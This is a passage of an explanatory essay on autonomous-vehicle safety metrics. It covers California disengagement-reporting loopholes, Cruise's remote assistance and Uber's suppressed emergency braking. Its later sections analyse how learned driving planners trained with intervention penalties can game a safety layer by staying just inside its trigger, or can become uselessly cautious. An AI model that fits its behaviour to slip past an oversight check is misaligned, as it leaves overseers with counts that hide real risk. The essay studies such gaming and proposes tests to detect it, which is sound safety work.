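A company can also lower its count by shifting its driving to operations that it doesn't have to report. Waymo did this on a large scale when it expanded its commercial service, which runs under a deployment permit that the reports did not cover. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025) gives this shift as the likely reason that California's reported test miles halved between 2023 and 2024.

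Waymo had a business reason for the shift, because a company needs a deployment permit to charge passengers. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that Waymo drove just over half of its commercial miles with passengers.

The shift may even have made Waymo's published rate look worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company drives a million miles with mature software that needs an override every 50,000 miles, and another million with new software that needs one every 5,000. That makes 220 overrides in 2 million miles, or about one every 9,100. If the company moves the mature software to a deployment permit, its reported count falls to 200, but its rate worsens to one every 5,000 miles. More importantly, the public could no longer see disengagement data for the driving that affected it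 most.

Tesla's customers drive in California with "Full Self-Driving", but Tesla classes the software as driver assistance, which is exempt from the state's reporting requirement. The Star's *Musk touts California robotaxis but Tesla does nothing to get permits* (2026) reports that Tesla had logged no test miles with the state since 2019 and only 562 since 2016. Even the service Tesla launched in the San Francisco Bay Area as "Robotaxi" uses human drivers with that software, according to Statement's *Big promises, zero miles*.

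Tesla's exemption has a legal basis, since the driver has to supervise the system throughout. But most test cars also have someone supervising them. Templeton recounts in *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more* that Uber once claimed the same exemption and the DMV made it back down. The department reasoned that the exemption depends on the kind of system a company is trying to build, not on whether a person supervises it. Templeton, who has the Tesla software in his own car, guessed in 2022 that its miles per intervention would be among the worse figures in the state's reports.

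### Remote help at Cruise

When a remote assistant approves a path around an obstacle, the car stays in automated mode, so the disengagement count doesn't rise even though the planner needed help. Gizmodo quotes Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, as saying in November 2023 that remote staff assisted the company's cars 2 to 4 percent of the time on average in complex urban environments. Cruise added that a remote assistance session typically occurred every four to five miles. The previous year, it had reported one disengagement every 96,000 miles in cars with safety drivers.

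The two figures measure different things, so the gap does not mean that Cruise was hiding thousands of dangerous events. According to Teslarati, Vogt said that the cars often requested help before it was clear they needed it. The cars resolved many of these requests themselves before anyone looked, and a person confirmed many others in a few seconds. Some took longer and involved guiding the car through a tricky situation. According to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*, Cruise also said that its assistants did not steer the cars and that each one covered 15 to 20 vehicles. Most sessions were therefore probably not overrides.

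Even so, reporting zero disengagements meant very little for these cars. Templeton notes that Cruise reported none in its first 6,400 driverless miles and calls this good. At the 2023 rate, the cars would have started between 1,300 and 1,600 assistance sessions over that distance.

The count also omitted some serious failures. By 16 August 2023, San Francisco's transport agency had processed reports of 431 incidents involving driverless Cruise cars, according to the City and County of San Francisco (2023). These included cars stopping in traffic lanes and failing to yield, sometimes to emergency responders. Cruise's use of uncounted remote help is well documented, but there is no evidence that it adopted remote help to improve its figures. A driverless taxi service needs some way to help cars in situations their software can't handle, and it is safer to request that help early.

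### Uber's suppressed braking

The clearest case of a company making its safety software less sensitive comes from Uber. On 18 March 2018, one of its test cars killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes two changes that made the car less likely to brake in an emergency.

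Uber had switched off the forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. Volvo's braking would have acted as a safety layer under Uber's planner, but with it switched off there were no activations to count, however badly the planner drove.

Uber's own software also had a delay called action suppression. If avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³, the software held off braking for one second. During that second, it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but the software did not alert them. After the second was up, the car braked if it could still avoid the crash within those limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed down gradually.

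In Tempe, the sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and did not identify an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. It then suppressed its response until 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator was looking down towards her phone until about a second before impact and began to steer only 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

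The delay alone probably made a modest difference to the impact speed. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 43 mph and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. It would have needed about 27 metres to stop when braking at 7 m/s². Because the software also limited how fast braking could build up, braking at once would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. Switching off Volvo's system may have mattered more. In Volvo's simulations of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, which assumed perfect sensors, the system avoided a collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

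Uber had engineering reasons for both changes. It told the NTSB that it introduced the delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. MIT Technology Review also reported in 2018 that Uber wanted to reduce "erratic vehicle behavior". Unnecessary hard braking can itself be dangerous, and in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's automated cars, another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The change to Volvo's system was made because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands.

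The NTSB accepted that a brief delay before braking may be technically reasonable, but concluded that Uber's limits on emergency braking had made testing riskier. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. It also noted that Uber expected operators to intervene in such emergencies only if a collision was imminent, which resembles the late takeovers that worry Koopman. Nothing in the investigation suggests that Uber did any of this to improve a published count.

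After the crash, Uber phased out action suppression and changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's system could stay on. It reported no increase in false hard braking, although by then it had lowered its maximum test speed from 45 mph to 25 mph.

### Would another public measure be any better?

If a figure affects a company's reputation, the company has a reason to improve that figure by the easiest means available. Templeton conceded this when a reader asked whether any safety measure could avoid perverse incentives. He replied that it was very hard and that companies would "develop to the test". He would rather measure crashes after they happen and, in the early years, make a robot's crash cost two or three times as much as a negligent human's.

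Dropping a flawed measure also has a downside. Consumer Watchdog praised California for publishing the disengagement and crash reports, and noted that Arizona, Washington, Michigan and Pennsylvania did not require such reports. SFCTA still included disengagements in its proposed permit standards in 2025, alongside collisions, unplanned stops and obstruction of emergency responders.

Narrowing the definition of a disengagement misleads readers but leaves the road as safe as before, whereas discouraging takeovers weakens the main protection that other road users have from a prototype. This is the strongest reason to prefer a measure that does not penalise a cautious safety driver. California's 2026 measures do better on that point than the old count, but they do less well against some of the other ways a company can improve its figures without improving the planner.

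| Route | What helps in the 2026 rules | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Easier miles | Companies give coordinates for system failures, stuck cars and hard braking | They give no locations for uneventful miles |
| Slower takeovers | Purely precautionary takeovers no longer count | A quiet red-light violation goes unrecorded unless an officer sees it |
| Narrower reporting | Fixed thresholds define hard braking | The company decides what counts as a system failure |
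| Another permit or level | Reports of crashes, miles and stuck cars cover commercial service | Hard-braking reports cover only testing |
| Remote help | Companies report stuck cars that a person has to drive | They do not have to report how often staff give advice |
| Less sensitive software | Crash reports can reveal the consequences | Fewer activations can also mean fewer hard-braking reports |

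The rules also make it harder to avoid reporting by choosing a lower automation level. Under the California DMV's new definition, a car counts as autonomous if the company designed it with the goal of reaching Level 3 or above. The department can consult demonstrations, other agencies' reports and the media to decide. A company must also log 50,000 test miles with a safety driver before it can test an ordinary car without one. Tesla would therefore have to start reporting miles if it wanted to run driverless cars in the state.

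Companies applying to test or operate without a driver must describe what triggers remote help, how quickly staff respond and how long the signals take. Those descriptions would let the department ask good questions about a service like Cruise's, but they do not provide a rate of remote help that anyone can track over time.

The hard-braking measure gives companies a new incentive to make safety software less sensitive. In the stopped-van example, the safety layer brakes at 6 m/s², which triggers a report on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more. The company could avoid the report by having the layer start four metres earlier and brake at 4.9 m/s², which would be gentler and leave more braking in reserve. It could also avoid many reports by adding a delay like Uber's, so that the car ignores hazards that clear within a second, but the delay would make the car slower to react to real hazards.

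## How a planner can learn to stay just inside the trigger

Engineers can also lower a count without meaning to. If they train a planner by machine learning and penalize it for each override, training reinforces any behaviour that reduces the penalty, whether that is driving better or staying just short of what triggers an override.

In the stopped-van example, the safety layer intervenes if the car gets within 21 metres without braking. A planner that waits until 22 metres and then brakes at 5.8 m/s² stops in the same place without activating the layer, but brakes almost as hard as the layer would have. If late braking saves time, a planner penalised only for activations will learn to brake at about 22 metres instead of 38.

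### How training turns the count into a target

In reinforcement learning, a planner tries commands, usually in simulation, and an algorithm adjusts the planner to earn more of a numerical reward. Engineers often penalise each activation or takeover by subtracting either a fixed amount from the reward or an amount that grows with the size of the correction. With a fixed penalty, a car loses no reward whether it stays 20 centimetres or 20 metres clear of the trigger.

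A planner can learn to stay just inside the trigger without anyone intending it. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that some common learning algorithms ignore overrides, while others learn to avoid the ones that reduce their reward.

A team can produce the same effect without any penalty by training several versions of the planner and keeping the one with the fewest activations. Some of the apparent improvement will be luck. If ten versions drive equally well and each averages ten activations per test, the lowest count will be five or fewer about half the time. But if some versions drive faster by passing closer to the trigger without setting it off, a team that also cares about speed will tend to keep those.

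### Why a steadier planner may drive closer

A simple model shows how the count and the driving can come apart. Suppose a planner follows another car and chooses an average margin m, the distance it keeps beyond the gap at which the layer steps in. Each metre of margin costs c, because the car makes slower progress or others cut in front. The actual margin varies around the average along a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and each activation costs λ. The expected cost of one following situation is:

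cost = cm + λΦ(−m/σ)

Φ(−m/σ) is the probability that the margin falls below zero, which sets off the layer. The best margin is the one at which another metre would cost exactly as much as it saves in expected penalties:

m = σ √(2 ln(λ / (cσ√(2π))))

Suppose the penalty for one activation equals the penalty for 100 metres of margin, so λ/c is 100 metres. The table compares two planners trained with this penalty, one of which holds its position twice as steadily. The last two rows show what happens if engineers make the layer activate earlier without retraining either planner.

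| | Less steady planner | Steadier planner |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of position, σ | 1 m | 0.5 m |
| Average margin | 2.7 m | 1.5 m |
| Situations with an activation | 0.33% | 0.15% |
| Same, with the trigger 0.25 m further out | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Same, with the trigger 1 m further out | 4% | 17% |

The steadier planner has half as many activations as the other planner, although it drives 1.2 metres closer to the car ahead. Its steadiness is an improvement, but in training it learned to use that steadiness to follow more closely. Moving the trigger out by a quarter of a metre removes its advantage, and moving the trigger out by a metre gives the steadier planner about four times as many activations as the other.

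### When staying just inside is good driving

A planner that stays just inside a well-placed trigger does what the layer's designer wanted. If the required gap includes enough reserve for an emergency, extra distance only wastes road space. If the real danger begins well inside the trigger, the steadier planner is also the safer one. Without the layer, it would be more than a metre too close in fewer than one in two million situations, compared with about one in 10,000 for the less steady planner.

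Learning to stay inside a trigger can also be harmless when a cautious person sets it. The safety driver in the van example takes over at 42 metres, just before the planner would have braked at 38. A planner trained to avoid takeovers might learn to brake at 43 metres. This makes little difference to safety, but the people in the car will probably be more comfortable.

Staying just inside the trigger does harm when the trigger leaves out some danger. In the earlier following-distance example, the layer required a gap of about 40 metres, assuming that the car could brake at 4 m/s². If worn brakes or a damp road reduced that to 3.93 m/s², the car would need another metre. This braking error of less than 2 percent would leave the steadier planner too close in 17 percent of situations, and the other planner in only 4 percent. The layer would still use the old distance, so the steadier planner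 would still log fewer interventions.

### Kamran's penalty for each intervention

Kamran, Engelgeh and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Safety Interference for Safe and Comfortable Automated Driving*, trained planners to cross or merge at simulated junctions where parked obstacles hid some of the traffic. Their safety layer assumed the worst case, such as a hidden car approaching at top speed. It allowed a command only if the planner's car could still stop short of the junction or clear it in time. The planner earned 1 point for getting through the junction and lost 1 point if the layer stepped in, which also ended the training run.

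They compared the result with a rule-based planner that always took the fastest command the layer allowed, so it kept no extra margin of its own. Their learned planner needed 83 percent less "safety interference", which is the sum of the squared emergency jerk commands per crossing. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. Because this measure is not a count of interventions, one harsh intervention can outweigh several mild ones.

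The learned planner estimates a range of outcomes for each command, and engineers can choose after training how much weight it gives to the bad ones. The table shows the ranges across three test conditions. "Standard learning" is a planner that was trained with the same reward but considers only the average outcome.

| Planner | Average crossing time | Interference |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | About 7.7 s | 84–103 |
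| Learned, fastest setting | 8.8–9.9 s | 25–43 |
| Learned, most comfortable setting | 11.1–12.2 s | 10–26 |
| Standard learning | 20.0–21.4 s | 11–20 |

At the most comfortable setting, the car took 43 to 57 percent longer to cross than the rule-based planner, though Kamran and colleagues describe the increase in crossing time as slight. At the fastest setting it took 14 to 28 percent longer, and interference still fell by more than half. The extra time is worth it for passengers, since emergency jerks are unpleasant.

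The result is weaker evidence about skill. The layer prevented every collision, so collision counts can't show which planner drives better. Kamran and colleagues also tried ten settings of the learned planner and reported the best one for each measure, which selects for a low count on a small scale. They did not report how close the planner came to the trigger, so the layer could have interfered less because the planner anticipated other drivers better, kept a larger margin or fit the layer's rule more precisely.

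### When the penalty breeds too much caution

The planner trained by standard learning had the opposite problem. It had low interference because it waited, but it took more than two and a half times as long to cross as the rule-based planner. Kamran and colleagues found that penalties based on worst-case assumptions tended to produce either a very conservative planner or a fast one with too many interventions. They also cite Lazarus and colleagues' work on an aircraft autopilot, where higher penalties encouraged more conservative flying and lower ones led to faster flying with more interruptions.

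In the following-distance model, a larger penalty alone makes the planner only slightly more cautious. Raising it tenfold adds about 75 centimetres to the less steady planner's margin and 35 centimetres to the steadier one's. Uncertainty has a larger effect: if the planner's position relative to the trigger varied by 5 metres instead of 1, it would keep a margin of about 10 metres with the original penalty. Kamran's layer allowed for measurement errors three times their typical size, which may be one reason waiting was worthwhile.

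The model also assumes that the car has to drive. If the car can stay where it is, and the expected penalties for a trip exceed the reward for finishing it, the best policy is not to set off.

Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) report an example of this from a driving simulator in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*. A person supervised the planner during training and took over when it got into trouble. When they gave the planner a fixed penalty for each takeover, the trained car never left its starting point. They attribute this to people reacting late. The penalty can then fall on a correct command that the planner issues just after its mistake, so the planner can't learn which behaviour to avoid.

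Removing the penalty also failed. The car drove straight for the edge of the road, because during training this had made the person take over and demonstrate good driving. Neither version completed any test trips. The version that worked applied a penalty only at the start of each takeover, and made it larger the more the planner's command differed from the person's. It completed 83 percent of its test trips.

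The two failures are limited evidence because Li, Peng and Zhou ran at least some of these comparisons only once. They also acknowledge that their successful planner drove conservatively and often yielded at junctions. The supervisor had usually intervened by slowing the car, so the planner learned to drive slowly.

A heavier penalty can have benefits too. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained a simulated drone to follow a figure of eight that extended slightly beyond the permitted area, so following it closely meant pushing against the limit. They penalised the squared size of each correction and tried four weights for this penalty.

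| Penalty weight | Score with the layer | Score without the layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With the layer on, the score peaked at a moderate penalty and fell at the largest, although the differences were smaller than the spread between runs. The penalty had a larger effect on how much the drone depended on the layer. With the two lightest penalties, the drone could barely follow the path without the layer, but with the two heaviest it scored the same with or without it. The drone still broke the limits when the layer was off, but less often as the penalty rose.

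### Driving experiments from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments show that training a planner to avoid overrides can improve the driving itself. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), the drifting vehicle's training runs got longer as the corrections became fewer, because the vehicle no longer strayed far enough from its path to end the run.

The best evidence comes from a real test vehicle. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Execution*, first trained a planner to imitate a human driver, then let it practise around obstacles with a safety layer that could correct its commands. They added a second model to predict how many corrections would follow each command, and penalised commands predicted to lead to more. A driver who enters a bend badly may need no correction until halfway round, and this method penalises the bad entry.

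On a course where an obstacle blocked one of the routes the human had demonstrated, the layer corrected 0.68 percent of the new planner's commands, compared with 4.31 percent for the imitating planner. On a figure-of-eight course, the vehicle's average closest distance to an obstacle rose from 0.68 to 0.80 metres, and its time fell from 18.2 to 15.4 seconds. With corrections switched off, the new planner completed all 20 trials there, while the imitating planner completed 13.

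A planner that had only learned to stay just inside the trigger would be unlikely to improve in clearance, speed and reliability all at once. However, Li, Wang and colleagues measured corrections on one course and clearance on another, and they published averages, which can hide a cluster of close passes. In simulation, removing the predictor of future corrections raised the correction rate from 0.72 to 1.98 percent. It also cut safe completions with corrections turned off from 100 to 91.6 percent, so the penalty probably helped the planner learn to drive.

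A falling count is harder to interpret when the trigger changes during training. In *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026), Hu, Huang and colleagues gave control to an expert planner whenever a signal they call "fear" rose above a threshold. The signal combines the predicted chance of a violation with the prediction model's uncertainty, and the threshold drops in unfamiliar situations. Takeovers jumped when the researchers moved the car to a new route, then declined.

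Better driving would explain the decline in takeovers, but so would two changes in the trigger. As the prediction model learned the new route, its uncertainty would fall and the threshold would rise, and both would reduce takeovers even if the car drove as before. Hu and colleagues also trained the planner to keep the fear signal low, and that same signal triggered the takeovers. Their collision tests without the expert are therefore more informative than the takeover count. In unfamiliar scenarios with deliberately hostile traffic, the planner collided in 13 percent of runs, compared with 44 percent for a conventionally trained one.

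A similar difficulty arises in the lane-changing experiments of *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026). A teacher steps in less as the student planner improves, so the intervention count depends on the teacher's rule as well as the student's driving.

Other designs reward the margin itself. *Beyond Safety Filtering* (2026) bases part of the reward on how fully each command satisfies the safety condition. *RefineDrive* (2026) scores a planned path by its clearance, its time to collision and how well it stays on the road, because a pass-or-fail test doesn't distinguish a wide margin from a narrow one. It still rewards larger margins after the path passes the test, but less strongly, and adds a reward for progress.

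In the following-distance model, such a reward would add only 11 centimetres to the steadier planner's margin if it offset half the penalty for each metre. If it offset the whole penalty, nothing in the model would limit how far the planner backed away.

Another option is to drop the penalty, since the theorem in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* doesn't require one. But the planner might then set off the trigger constantly. The activation count would reflect how close the planner drives to the trigger, but the car wouldn't keep a larger gap.

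### Has anyone seen margins bunch at a trigger?

The model predicts that margins in driving will bunch just inside a trigger, but nobody appears to have published a measurement of this effect.

Some experiments have had the right conditions for a planner to learn this. In *Autonomous Driving using Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated car on a two-lane highway with a supervisor that replaced any command predicted to bring another vehicle within 18 metres. The reward subtracted a fixed amount when the gap to the car ahead was under the same 18 metres, or when the simulated car closed on it too quickly, and gave nothing extra for a longer gap. In the training data, each replaced command also carried the same penalty as a collision, more than 100 times the penalty for a short gap.

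This reward gives the planner a strong incentive to stay beyond 18 metres but almost no incentive to stay much further away. Chen and colleagues reported no collisions in training, compared with 129 in 1,500 runs without the supervisor. They did not report the gaps the planner kept, so we can't tell whether it settled at, say, 19 metres or 40. A record of the gap at each moment would have shown this.

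### Testing for skill and for trigger avoidance

Engineers can start by plotting the margins. In the model, the less steady planner is within two metres of triggering the layer in 23 percent of situations, and the steadier one in 85 percent. The activation count shows only that the steadier planner triggers the layer half as many times.

Comparing margins also takes far less data than comparing activation rates, because every situation provides a margin. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference in activation rates at the usual 5 percent significance level, engineers would need about 12,000 independent situations with each planner. They would need only about ten with each to detect the difference in average margin.

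Gaps can cluster near the trigger even if the planner hasn't learned to avoid it. The layer can cause this by holding the car at the minimum gap, so engineers should separately analyse the moments when it was active. A skilled planner may also keep a steady gap that happens to be near the trigger. To test for this, engineers can train two copies of the planner, one with the layer set at 40 metres and the other at 45. If the second copy's typical gap is about five metres longer, the planner learned its distance from the trigger. If the two copies keep the same gap, the planner probably learned it from something else in its training.

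The moved-trigger test takes less work because it needs no retraining. Engineers freeze the planner, make the layer intervene slightly earlier and measure how much the activation rate rises. In the model, moving the trigger one metre multiplies the less steady planner's rate by 13 and the steadier one's by about 110. The highway-merging experiments in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) have a setup that would suit this test, with a layer that has its own safety margin above an unchanged planner. They count close approaches rather than collisions because collisions are too rare in short simulations.

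On the road, engineers can run the second trigger silently, so that it logs events without changing the planner's commands. They can then compare several trigger distances on the same drive without adding interventions. A silent trigger shows how often the car came within each distance, but not how a stricter layer would have changed the rest of the drive.

The planner's developers should not know where the test trigger is. If they see the result after every change and keep the versions that do best, they end up tuning the planner to the trigger even though it is hidden. An independent team could choose a new trigger distance for each major release and report the result only once.

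Varying the trigger during training should also make it harder for a planner to fit its driving to the trigger. In the model, if the trigger's position varies unpredictably between situations with a standard deviation of one metre, the steadier planner's best margin doubles from 1.5 to 3 metres, because the trigger is no longer in a fixed place. The drawback is a longer gap everywhere, even where the original trigger was sufficient.

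These distance tests cannot reveal dangers unrelated to distance. For example, Xu and colleagues' planners failed to yield at a roundabout under a layer with no right-of-way rule. Engineers therefore need a list of other harms, ideally written before training starts. For a rule about the gap to the car ahead, the list might include sudden braking by the car behind, failures to yield and unfinished trips. Running the planner without its layer also helps. So does checking which layer's corrections have fallen, because Wang's heating controllers reduced their total corrections mostly by staying within the guard's limits.

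The planner that brakes for the van from 22 metres would pass a count of activations but fail a check on hard braking, because its deceleration of 5.8 m/s² is above California's threshold of 5 m/s².
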